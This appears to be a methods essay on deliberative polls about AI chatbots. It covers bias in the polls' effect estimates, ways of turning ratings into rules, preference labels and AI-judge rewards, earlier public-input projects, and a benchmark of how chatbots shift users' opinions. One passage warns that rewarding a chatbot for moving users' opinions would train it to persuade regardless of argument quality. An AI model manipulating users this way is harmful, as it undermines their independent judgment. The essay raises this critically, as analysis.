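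The later poll on AI glasses also had a control group, but in the American report the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared it with the participants only before deliberation. The two groups differed significantly on two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses. For workplaces and schools, controls rated this 3.35 and participants 2.56. For private settings, the ratings were 3.25 and 2.49. The report does not give the controls' second ratings, so it is unclear how much of the change in that poll would have happened without deliberation. As a rough guide, none of the 144 control-group averages in the 2023 results moved by more than 0.58 points. Outside events alone are therefore unlikely to explain the largest American changes on AI glasses, of 1.0 to 1.3 points, but they could explain changes of a third of a point.

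### When participants and controls start apart

The largest effect in Germany was on whether chatbots should take their information primarily from sources in the user's own country. Participants' average rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's average fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference-in-differences is therefore 0.48 + 0.53, or 1.01 points. Chang and colleagues attribute effects of this kind to taking part in the forum.

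More than half of the effect comes from the fall among the controls, who did not deliberate. They had started 0.70 points above the participants. If that gap was partly due to chance in who was in each group and how they felt that day, regression to the mean would have brought the two averages closer even without deliberation. Difference-in-differences counts this convergence as an effect of deliberation. Clifton and Clifton point out that subtracting first scores does not correct for regression to the mean.

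An alternative is to adjust for the first rating. Researchers estimate from the data how many points higher a person's second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first. If this slope is b, then the adjusted effect is:

effect = (participants' second average − controls' second average) − b × (participants' first average − controls' first average)

For German opinion on national sources, this is (5.80 − 5.49) − b × (5.32 − 6.02), or 0.31 + 0.70b. That gives 1.01 if b is 1, the same as the difference-in-differences, and 0.66 if b is 0.5. When ratings are equally spread out in both surveys, the slope among controls equals the test-retest correlation, so a reasonable guess for b is about 0.6, which gives 0.73. The participants started below the controls and finished above them, and regression to the mean can close a gap but can't reverse it. The effect therefore appears to be real,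 but it may be a quarter to a third smaller than the published figure.

The adjustment makes more difference to some of the other seven significant German results:

| Proposal | Participants' first average minus controls' | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted effect if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use mainly national sources | −0.70 | +1.01 | +0.73 |
| Chatbots for information should be predictable | −0.14 | +0.71 | +0.65 |
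| Draw on local organizations' views unless they conflict with human rights | +0.06 | +0.64 | +0.66 |
| Respond to emotional cues if the user is informed | +0.20 | +0.62 | +0.70 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is informed | −1.06 | +0.60 | +0.19 |
| Draw on perspectives from the country that created the chatbot | −0.35 | +0.51 | +0.37 |
| Let people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing | −0.72 | +0.45 | +0.16 |
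| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | +0.64 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The groups' first ratings differed significantly on five of these eight proposals, and on all five the gap then narrowed or reversed. The three effects that shrink below 0.2 would probably no longer be significant. All three concern relationships, so a developer could easily read them as a consistent German shift toward permissiveness about AI and intimacy. But on the proposal about people using chatbots in their relationships, German participants' ratings hardly moved, from 3.16 to 3.04, and the effect exists because the controls' ratings fell from 3.88 to 3.31.

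Adjusting for regression to the mean can also make an effect larger. On making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, Germans who deliberated started 0.77 points below the controls and finished 0.95 below, a difference-in-differences of −0.19. But regression to the mean should have narrowed the gap, so if b is 0.6, the adjusted effect is −0.49. The Brazilian result on past conversations also grows, from −1.15 to about −1.43, because the participants started out more opposed than the controls and moved further away from them.

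Ding and Li explain that difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, while adjustment requires that people with the same first rating would, without deliberation, have had the same distribution of second ratings in both groups. If the participants were a different kind of person from the controls and would have stayed 0.70 points below them indefinitely, each group would regress toward its own average, the gap would remain, and the difference-in-differences estimate of 1.01 would be right. If the gap was due to chance, the adjusted estimate is right. When b is less than 1 and the participants start lower, difference-in-differences always gives the higher estimate. If either assumption holds, the true effect lies between the two estimates or equals one of them, which for national sources means between about 0.73 and 1.01. If neither holds, the true effect could be outside that range.

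The German data suggest, but don't establish, that the groups' initial differences were due to chance. On the 13 proposals where the groups' first ratings differed significantly, the gap averaged 0.67 points in the first survey and 0.40 in the same direction in the second. About 60% of the gap remained, as would be expected from regression to the mean with a correlation of 0.6. But deliberation could also have narrowed the gaps, and picking the proposals with the largest initial gaps guarantees some regression even if the groups differ in lasting ways.

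### Why the two groups may differ

Both groups in 2023 consisted of people who had said they were interested in taking part, which avoids comparing volunteers with people who would never have volunteered. But finishing the study demanded much more of the participants, who had to give up a weekend, than of the controls, who only had to answer another survey:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
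|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitees who deliberated and finished | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Controls who finished | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |
| Proposals with significantly different first ratings | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 19 |

People who came for the weekend may have had more free time, more interest in AI or more confidence about speaking in a group than those who stayed away. Weighting by age, gender and education does not directly correct for these differences. It may not have fully balanced education either, since 21.7% of Brazilian participants had at most a primary education, compared with 13.2% of Brazilian controls.

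Even so, the first ratings matched well in Brazil, Spain and the United States, which together had six significant differences among 108 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Germany had 13 out of 36, when chance would produce about two. Turnout does not obviously explain this, because German turnout was close to the average. German participants were warier than the controls about romance with chatbots and about the use of people's online activity, and they were more favorable to authoritative sources such as the World Health Organization. Perhaps more cautious Germans were more willing to give up a weekend to discuss the subject. Or perhaps the German control group, which had only 236 people, was unrepresentative by chance. That can produce many significant differences at once, because the same people rated every proposal.

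Chang and colleagues describe the German differences as small and note that the two groups were always on the same side of the scale, or both near the middle. That is reassuring about whether the participants represent German opinion, but less so about the estimated effects, because a starting gap of 0.7 points is larger than most of them.

Existing data could help show where the gap arose, because all the invitees answered the first survey, including those who later stayed away. If the 1,005 Germans invited to deliberate had the same average first ratings as the 291 assigned to the control group, the gap came from who turned up or who finished. If the averages already differed, it came from the assignment. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the assignment was random.

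### Ways to make the comparison fairer

Adjusting for first ratings is the easiest remedy because it needs no new data. Clifton and Clifton recommend it for all randomized trials that measure a score before and after treatment, partly because it also tends to make estimates more precise. Adjustment can change a trial's conclusion. *Effectiveness of a peer-based intervention on loneliness and social isolation* reports a trial among older Chinese immigrants in Canada. The group receiving support started with much higher barriers to social participation than the control group. Their barriers fell, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the first scores. For the AI polls, adjustment is less conclusive than in a randomized trial with little dropout, because it can't correct for unmeasured differences between people who attend and people who don't. It is sensible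 to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates and to be cautious where they disagree.

A second survey before deliberation would address regression more directly. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on trials of pain treatments, suggests repeated assessments before treatment to establish patients' true starting point. In a deliberative poll, researchers could use the first survey to identify people with extreme views and the second to measure their starting point. In the example with an average of 6 and a correlation of 0.6, people who gave a 10 in the first survey would average 8.4 in the second. If passing influences were the only reason for that fall, this group would average 8.4 again after a weekend with no effect, so any further change would be evidence of persuasion.

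Averaging the two early ratings would also reduce the noise. The share of variance due to settled opinion would rise from 60% to 75%, and someone whose two ratings averaged 10 would have an expected later rating of 9, compared with 8.4 for someone who gave a single rating of 10. The extra survey would also give the lab the test-retest correlation for each proposal, which developers need to interpret individual changes. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that people start forming opinions because researchers keep asking them.

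Researchers who want to know whether people with extreme views change more can group participants by something other than the rating under study, such as party, chatbot use or answers to a related question from an earlier survey. This works if the chance factors that shift the rating do not also affect the grouping. A related question in the same survey is less safe, since someone in a bad mood might answer everything more harshly.

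The organizers could also balance the groups before inviting anyone. The pain article recommends stratified randomization, in which researchers sort people into bands by initial score, then randomly assign the people in each band to treatment or control. The 2023 organizers had first ratings before the weekend, so they could have done this for a few important proposals, though not for all 36 at once. The groups can still become unbalanced if different kinds of people drop out of each.

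Only analysis by invitation avoids the bias from selective attendance. Researchers compare everyone they invited with everyone they assigned to the control group, whether or not the invitees came. If the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance before deliberation. However, invitees who stay away dilute the measured effect. If deliberation raises attendees' ratings by 1 point and 38.9% of invitees attend, the average difference is only 0.39 points. Dividing it by the attendance rate recovers the 1 point, as long as an invitation has no effect on people who stay home, but also makes the margin of error about 2.6 times as large. Higher attendance reduces both the dilution and the increase in the margin of error. In the Tanzanian experiment on natural gas, more than 90% of invitees came, so the dilution was slight.

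This analysis is impossible for the 2023 chatbot poll because the organizers sent the second survey only to attendees and the controls. Sending it to the roughly 2,400 other invitees would have taken no additional discussion time, and their answers would also have shown whether people who decline to deliberate change their minds in the same way as the control group.

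## Turning ratings into written rules and training labels

Before developers can train a model on ratings of general proposals, they have to work out what those ratings imply for particular replies. Suppose someone supports letting chatbots use past conversations if the user is informed, and a chatbot suggests a nut-free recipe because the user mentioned an allergy last month. The rating doesn't settle whether a notice at sign-up was enough or the chatbot should also say why it chose that recipe.

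A developer could avoid this step by asking the public to judge outputs directly. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that such judgments mix what people want to happen with what they predict a reply will do. Someone who wants a user in a health crisis to survive may prefer the more dangerous reply because they lack medical knowledge. Konya and colleagues propose that the public set objectives and experts write rules to meet them. The proposals in the AI polls fall between objectives and rules. For example, support for using past conversations "if the user is informed" combines a wish for people to control their data with a guess that telling them will give them control.

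There are three main ways to get from ratings to training. A developer can turn well-supported proposals into written rules, convert each person's ratings into pairwise preferences, or have an AI judge apply the supported proposals to outputs. The American ratings on past conversations, which Chang and colleagues published for both surveys, can go through all of them:

| Proposal | Short name | Average rating | Support | Opposition |
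|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Silent use | 5.11 → 4.15 | 43.7% → 34.0% | 35.7% → 51.8% |
| Use them if the user is informed | Disclosed use | 6.87 → 6.96 | 67.2% → 74.5% | 13.0% → 14.3% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can access and delete the history | Deletable use | 6.98 → 7.50 | 67.3% → 78.0% | 12.0% → 9.1% |

The order of the averages is the same in both surveys, but the margins grew. Disclosed use averaged 1.76 points above silent use before deliberation and 2.81 points above it after. Deletable use averaged 0.11 points above disclosed use before deliberation and 0.54 after. Subtracting the control group's changes leaves increases of about 0.6 and 0.5 points, respectively.

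### From a support threshold to a written rule

To write a specification from these ratings, a developer has to choose a threshold and turn the proposals that meet it into instructions.

There is no natural threshold for how much support a statement needs to become a rule. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wanted a set of principles from the public about as long as the one Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's list and added the public's most widely accepted statements until they had the same number of ideas. Konya and colleagues kept objectives supported by more than 75% of people overall and more than 66% of every demographic group they checked.

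With a simple majority rule, both American surveys lead to the same specification, which includes disclosed and deletable use and excludes silent use. But if the developer requires 75% support, no proposal passes in the first survey and only deletable use passes in the second, where disclosed use misses by half a percentage point. If the developer instead accepts any proposal with an average above 5, silent use passes in the first survey and fails in the second. The specification from the first survey would then permit chatbots to use past conversations with or without telling anyone, so its disclosure rule would have no effect.

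The double threshold from *Chain of Alignment* also gives different results for the two surveys if the four countries in the 2023 poll serve as the groups. Average support across countries rose from 74% to 78% for disclosed use and from 74% to 83% for deletable use. Support was above 66% in every country in both surveys. Both proposals would therefore narrowly fail based on the first survey and pass based on the second.

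Rewording rated statements as training rules takes judgment. Huang and colleagues turned statements such as "AI should be respectful" into instructions that begin "Choose the response that", because their training method compares two responses. They had to leave out statements that no choice between responses could satisfy, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. Deletable use has the same problem, since training cannot give users a delete button and engineers have to build one. The model's part might be a rule such as "When a reply draws on an earlier conversation, say so and explain how to delete the history." Participants never rated that rule. They may have had a one-time notice in mind and could find a reminder in every such reply annoying, much as most of them did not want a chatbot to announce in every reply that it is a bot.

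More specific wording gives the developer more control over the model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write principles for AI, cites Kundu and colleagues' finding that a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, but specific ones helped steer the finer details of its behavior. But each added detail also moves the rule further from what people endorsed. The best check is to show participants the finished wording and ask them to rate it.

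Supported proposals can also conflict. After deliberation, 67.1% of Americans wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, and 50.7% would let any chatbot give potentially offensive answers if users are informed. A specification has to define when the exception applies. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left such trade-offs to the model, which they list as a limitation.

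### When a majority depends on the survey or the count

Some proposals do cross the 50% line between surveys. The table shows one Spanish and six American examples, with support calculated both among all participants and among those who did not answer "don't know":

| Proposal | Support among all | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike (Spain) | 37.7% → 53.7% | 40.4% → 54.2% |
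| Chatbots with an entertaining personality should stay on topic (US) | 42.7% → 58.3% | 55.8% → 66.9% |
| Chatbots with such a personality may give offensive answers (US) | 45.1% → 52.7% | 51.8% → 57.5% |
| Any chatbot may do so if users are informed (US) | 44.5% → 50.7% | 49.2% → 54.1% |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed (US) | 47.1% → 51.7% | 50.6% → 54.9% |
| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalize (US) | 46.6% → 43.4% | 52.2% → 46.7% |
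| Users may interact with chatbots in any legal way, informed or not (US) | 46.3% → 41.8% | 51.8% → 44.4% |

Spanish participants went from minority to majority support for humanlike chatbots, however the "don't know" answers are counted. Support was at most 44.3% in the first survey, if all of those answers are counted as in favor, and at least 53.7% in the second, if all are counted as against. The average rating also crossed the midpoint, rising from 4.80 to 5.57. The control group was not asked this question, so it is unclear how much of the change came from deliberation. But Spanish participants also became more favorable to humanlike chatbots when the user is informed, by 0.70 points more than the controls, a statistically significant difference.

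The American result on keeping entertainment chatbots on topic is weaker evidence of a change of mind. Support rose by 15.6 points among all participants, to a majority, but 55.8% of those with an opinion were already in favor in the first survey. Support in that survey could have been between 42.7% and 66.2%, depending on how the undecided would have answered. The control group's average rating also rose, and the difference-in-differences of 0.28 points was not significant. The second survey therefore gives a developer firmer grounds for this rule, but the first survey did not show that Americans opposed it.

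Whether proposals seem to gain or lose a majority also depends on who is counted. Chang and colleagues published "don't know" shares for 25 of the American proposals. Among all participants, four of the 25 gained a majority and none lost one. Among those with an opinion, one gained a majority and two lost one. As fewer people answer "don't know", a majority rule that counts all participants tends to approve more proposals, including some that already had majority support among people with opinions. A developer should calculate support both ways and look closely at any rule that passes only one way.

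### From ratings to pairwise preferences

If a participant rated silent use 5 and disclosed use 8, the developer can record a preference for disclosed use. This only compares ratings from the same person, so it doesn't matter that some participants use the whole scale while others rarely go below 6.

The Bradley-Terry model then turns these comparisons into scores for the proposals, s_A and s_B, as it does for chatbot answers:

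P(B preferred to A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize the weighted log-likelihood, in which each comparison counts according to the participant's survey weight w:

sum over all comparisons of w × ln P(preferred proposal beats the other)

With only two proposals, the answer is simple:

s_B − s_A = ln(total weight of people who prefer B ÷ total weight of people who prefer A)

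Suppose one participant with a weight of 1.3 prefers disclosed use, and another with a weight of 0.7 prefers silent use. The score gap is ln(1.3 ÷ 0.7), or 0.62, which corresponds to a 65% chance of preferring disclosed use. Without the weights, the chance would be 50%.

The published averages do not show how many people preferred each proposal, but an assumption about the spread gives a rough idea. If the differences between a person's two ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the American results look like this:

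| Comparison | Average gap in ratings | Share with the stated preference | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed use over silent use | 1.76 → 2.81 | 72% → 83% | 0.95 → 1.55 |
| Deletable use over disclosed use | 0.11 → 0.54 | 51% → 57% | 0.06 → 0.29 |

The model has almost no preference about whether users can delete their history when it is based on the first survey, and a modest preference for letting them when it is based on the second.

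These scores are for rules, so the developer still needs outputs. A writer, or another model, can produce pairs of replies to the same request that differ only in which rule they follow. In the recipe example, one reply would leave out the nuts without comment, and the other would add that the user had mentioned an allergy in an earlier chat. The developer labels the pair with the share of people who prefer the second rule, 0.72 or 0.83, and trains the reward model to minimize:

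loss = −[p × ln P + (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)]

Here p is the share of people and P is the reward model's predicted probability. The loss is lowest when P equals p, so the model learns how divided people are as well as which side is larger.

Many datasets record only which option won. If the developer rounds 0.72 and 0.83 up to 1, the two surveys produce identical labels, and the increase from deliberation on past conversations is lost. The choice of survey then changes the labels only where the majority preference reverses. Rounding also treats a 51% preference for deletable use as unanimous.

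Pairwise conversion has other weaknesses. It treats ratings of 5 and 6 the same as ratings of 0 and 10, although a one-point difference could easily vanish if the same person answered again the next day. It produces no preference label for people who rated both proposals 10. It also makes sense only for proposals that offer alternatives in the same situation. A person who gives 9 to citing scientific sources and 4 to romantic chatbots has not chosen between them, and no pair of replies would test that choice. Finally, replies written to illustrate a rule may differ in length or politeness, and the reward model could learn to reward those features instead of adherence to the rule.

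### An AI judge that applies the rules

The remaining method keeps the rules as text. A developer gives an AI judge a user's request, a reply and a proposal the public supported, and asks how well the reply follows the proposal. The developer can use the judge's score as a reward, or have the judge compare two replies and use its choice as a training label. This applies the public's general judgments to millions of outputs without anyone having to read them.

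Konya and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge for replies about mental health. It scored how well each reply followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and they combined the scores:

reward = sum of (score on each rule × weight of the rule) ÷ sum of the weights

A rule's weight was the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. With a deliberative poll, the developer could instead use net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed. In the American data, the weight of disclosed use would go from 54.2 in the first survey to 60.2 in the second, and deletable use would go from 55.3 to 68.9.

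If a chatbot tells the user it is drawing on an earlier conversation but offers no way to delete that conversation, it follows the disclosure rule and breaks the deletion rule. Its reward is (54.2 − 55.3) ÷ 109.5, or −0.01, with the first survey's weights and −0.07 with the second's. With either survey, a chatbot that also allows deletion gets 1, and one that uses the history silently and doesn't allow deletion gets −1. The choice of survey therefore hardly changes the rewards if the developer uses the same two rules. It matters more if the developer includes every proposal with positive net support, because silent use had +8.0 in the first survey and −17.8 in the second. The judge would then receive contradictory rules from the first survey, and the silent chatbot would get −0.86 instead of −1.

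How well this works depends on the judge. Experts who rated 65 replies for Konya and colleagues largely agreed with the rule-based reward (a correlation of 0.84), but specialists had written those rules for a narrow subject. Vaguer rules leave more of the value judgment to the judge. For example, a proposal that chatbots "should use" past conversations could mean that they may or that they must, and a judge that assumes they must would penalize a good reply that ignored the user's history.

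The judge may also reflect other people's preferences. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a reasoning model that ranked replies according to the company's Model Spec. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. A developer could therefore base its rules on second-wave ratings, and the judge could still apply them in line with ordinary annotators' quick judgments.

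### Survey weights, uncertainty and "don't know"

Labels should carry the uncertainty of the poll with them. Survey weights make results less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can sway them. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If half of the 393 American participants had a weight of 1.3 and half had 0.7, they would provide as much information as about 361 equally weighted people. The margin of error at that size is about 5 points, so the 58.3% support for keeping entertainment chatbots on topic is clearly above half, but the true level of support for offensive answers if users are informed, measured at 50.7%, could be below half.

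A developer can show this in the specification by redrawing the sample at random many times, applying the threshold each time, and recording how often each proposal passes. With weights like those in the example, the rule on entertainment chatbots would pass a majority threshold in more than 99% of redraws, the Spanish rule on humanlike chatbots in about 93%, and the American rule on offensive answers in about 60%. These figures treat participants as independent, but people in the same discussion room influence one another. The developer should therefore redraw whole rooms, which would probably make the close results less certain. Rules that pass almost every time could become firm requirements, while those near 60% might become defaults that users can change.

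For pairwise labels, the same redrawing gives a range for p. The developer should redraw people or rooms, never single comparisons. Someone who rates three proposals supplies three comparisons, but if they prefer C to B and B to A, their preference for C over A follows from the other two. Counting all three as separate votes makes the estimate of p look more certain than it is.

A "don't know" answer should not become a 5 or a tie, because both would record a view the person did not express. The developer can leave out that person's comparison and publish how many people it excludes. But the people who remain may differ from those left out, especially in the first survey, where 23.5% of Americans had no opinion on keeping entertainment chatbots on topic. The developer can check whether the missing answers could change the label by calculating the result twice, first counting everyone left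 out as in favor and then counting them all as against.

### Pooling the surveys or rewarding the change

Putting both of each participant's ratings in the training set adds less information than doubling the number of participants would, because one person's two ratings are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.6, the 786 ratings from 393 Americans are equivalent to only about 491 independent ratings, and the margin of error on the average is about 26% larger than it would be if all 786 were independent.

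Pooling also produces results that match neither survey. Combining the two American surveys on entertainment chatbots gives a bare majority of 50.5% support, although support was 42.7% before deliberation and 58.3% after. In pairwise data, a participant who switched from favoring silent use to favoring disclosed use contributes one vote for each. The Bradley-Terry model treats these votes like those of two people who disagree, so someone who reconsidered and reached a firm view looks the same as someone who is undecided. Participants who did not change their minds count twice for their side. A developer who uses both surveys should label each rating with the survey and the person it came from.

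Using the change in ratings as a reward is worse, because a proposal can gain support and still be unpopular. German participants became more favorable to letting informed users use chatbots however they like, including for romance, but 50.5% still opposed it. Their average rating for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship fell by 0.29 points, but 77.8% still supported it. A reward based on change would train a German chatbot to be more romantic, the opposite of what participants wanted in both surveys. It would also penalize proposals that began near the top of the scale.

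A developer could go further and reward a chatbot for moving users' opinions in the same direction that deliberation did. This would train the chatbot to persuade people, whether or not it used good arguments.

### Earlier projects that used public input

Huang and colleagues describe the best-known attempt to train a model on rules from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, using Polis, an online platform where participants can also add their own statements. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

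They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups of people who vote alike, and this measure multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreement in each group. There were two groups, and the list of 95 ideas implied a cutoff of 0.723. A statement could reach this if 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723), but not if 95% of one group and 70% of the other did. Multiplying across more groups lowers the score, so the same cutoff would be far stricter for a poll with four groups.

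Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles and is then trained further on AI feedback based on the same principles. The model with the public's principles did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to give answers that resembled Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides. Participants had asked for impartiality, and following that principle can make a model's answers less similar to the public's own opinions.

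They had no direct test of whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects on political grounds that the process is a kind of majority rule. The group-aware measure protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but a minority spread across both groups can still lose every vote.

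Participants read and voted on one another's statements, but they had no balanced briefing, live discussion, access to experts or second survey. Their votes are therefore closer to first-wave ratings than to considered judgments.

Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted its models to understand the reasons for its rules and apply broad principles to new situations. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* contrasts this approach with the earlier, shorter list, which Anthropic used for automated feedback. The new text is still central to training, but Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* presents it as a description of the company's own intentions.

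Collective dialogues add more of the elements of deliberation. In these online exchanges, participants first learn about an issue, then write short answers to questions and vote on one another's answers. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used them to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft clauses, which experts and a second group of participants helped refine. A new sample of about 1,000 Americans then voted on the guidelines, and support ranged from 75% to 81%. Each set of guidelines took two weeks and about $10,000 to produce.

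The 2024 project on mental health applied a similar process to objectives instead of detailed guidelines, and support rose to between 96% and 98%. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. This is plausible, but the objectives may also have been too general to exclude much. Experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each type of question, and in doing so made many of the choices that people might have disagreed about. The project tested the rules as a way to score replies but did not train a model with them.

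In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of several prompts and explain their choices. A model applying OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI systems looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec, some of which OpenAI adopted after an internal review. OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, so this input could affect how its models behave. The company acknowledges as limitations that participants judged replies without weighing wider trade-offs and that it did not ask them to approve the final wording. It says better methods would allow more time for deliberation.

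### Predicting opinions after deliberation

If a model could predict how people would rate a proposal after deliberating, developers could get second-wave labels without organizing another weekend of discussion. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to rely on such predictions yet.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents against a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built the agents from the records of real respondents and put them into 83 groups of six to debate. In the real panel, support for resuming construction among people who chose a side rose from 57.0% in the first survey to 59.2% after deliberation. Four sets of agents began with support between 28.7% and 69.5%, and after three rounds of debate all four had a majority against resuming. Debate did not consistently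 bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave people and AI personas the same balanced information. People became less hostile toward the opposing political party, while personas run by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. A developer who used those personas to estimate how deliberation affects hostility would have got the direction wrong.

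AI agents that represent real users have a related problem. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Labels from such agents would probably understate the disagreement that a reward model needs to learn from soft labels.

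Other work trains models on different judgments from deliberation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used data from 7,500 Americans to build an AI judge that estimates how well a summary represents an individual participant's view. The study also found that AI-written summaries tend to underrepresent minority positions. The judge could help developers summarize what participants said, but it does not predict how their ratings would change.

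### What Meta did with its results

Meta used the 2023 poll for product decisions, according to its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. It reports that the results informed its strategy on what chatbots can remember and how far they should personalize replies. They also guided features such as user notifications about AI activity, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. Meta does not mention using the ratings to train a model, build a reward model or write a specification for training.

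Meta cites as an example an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Support after deliberation ranged from 74.4% in Germany to 84.4% in Spain, but in the first survey it already ranged from 67.2% in the United States to 78.0% in Brazil. A majority in every country had also wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default before deliberating. An ordinary poll would probably have given Meta similar guidance on both questions. The discussions may still have helped its teams understand why people held these views, and the stronger American support for letting users delete their history would have been a reason to prioritize that feature.

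Outsiders cannot easily check how much influence the results had, since Meta does not say what its teams would have done without them. When the 2024 results came out, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* said that Meta would publish more about how it acts on what participants say. The companies in the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum have a similar interest in designing agents. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the aim as understanding how the public thinks agents should develop and be governed. That aim does not commit any company to using the ratings in training.

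No developer is known to have trained a model on ratings from a deliberative poll, whether collected before or after deliberation. The individual records needed for pairwise labels exist, because the lab calculated its averages from them, but the published reports contain only totals for each country and some demographic groups.

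## Using opinion change to judge how AI influences users

Conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions, and developers need a way to tell acceptable influence from harmful influence. Deliberative polls may help, even if nobody trains a model on the ratings. In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues compare how people's ratings of proposals change after talking to a chatbot with how other people's ratings of the same proposals changed in a deliberative poll. The standard is the change between the poll's two surveys, not the ratings from either one.

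The same three researchers explain their reasoning in a blog post, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt). A model rewarded for leaving opinions alone might discourage people from changing their minds even when they wanted to. To reward it for moving opinions in a particular direction, developers would have to decide which opinions are right. The researchers propose instead that a chatbot should influence a user roughly as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a balanced briefing, a discussion with opponents and a chance to question experts are a fair way to change someone's mind.

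### How the experiment worked

Hewitt and colleagues took their proposals from four American polls:

| Poll | Participants | Proposals used | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | 12 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | 8 | Voting rules |
| Meta's chatbot poll, 2023 (US sample) | 393 | 36 | How chatbots should deal with users |

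(The counts by topic in the paper add up to 63. The supplement lists 65, because it includes two questions that ask people to place themselves between opposing views on chatbots.)

They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, had a text conversation with one of six chatbots, and rated the proposals again. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters of participants, chosen at random, discussed the topic they had rated. The rest, the control group, talked about travel. The control group was especially important because more than half of the proposals were about chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot could change someone's opinion of chatbots whatever they talked about.

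The researchers wanted to measure the models' ordinary behavior, so they did not tell the models to persuade anyone. In the topic conversations, they told the model only to keep its name and developer secret. Participants began with an editable, prewritten message asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner. On average, the conversations lasted about ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

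### Where chatbots and deliberation agreed

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the political proposals and 1.30 on the AI proposals. Some of this comes from people answering inconsistently when asked twice, but the changes were significantly larger than in the travel group.

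Hewitt and colleagues then compared each proposal's average change with its average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it after chatbot conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the AI proposals (p = 0.01). In the travel group, it was not significant for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

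These p-values indicate that an association is likely, but they don't measure how strong it is. If the test treated the proposals as independent, the p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.43 for the 29 political proposals and 0.42 for the 36 AI ones. With correlations of that size, and if opinion changes were normally distributed around zero, chatbots and deliberation would move opinion in the same direction on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. If the test allowed for similarities among proposals on the same topic, the correlations would have to be higher to give the same p-values.

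Random error also makes the match look weaker than it is, as the researchers point out. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of poll changes × reliability of chatbot changes)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between proposals that is real rather than sampling error. If reliability were 0.8 in both studies, an observed correlation of 0.43 would imply a true correlation of about 0.54.

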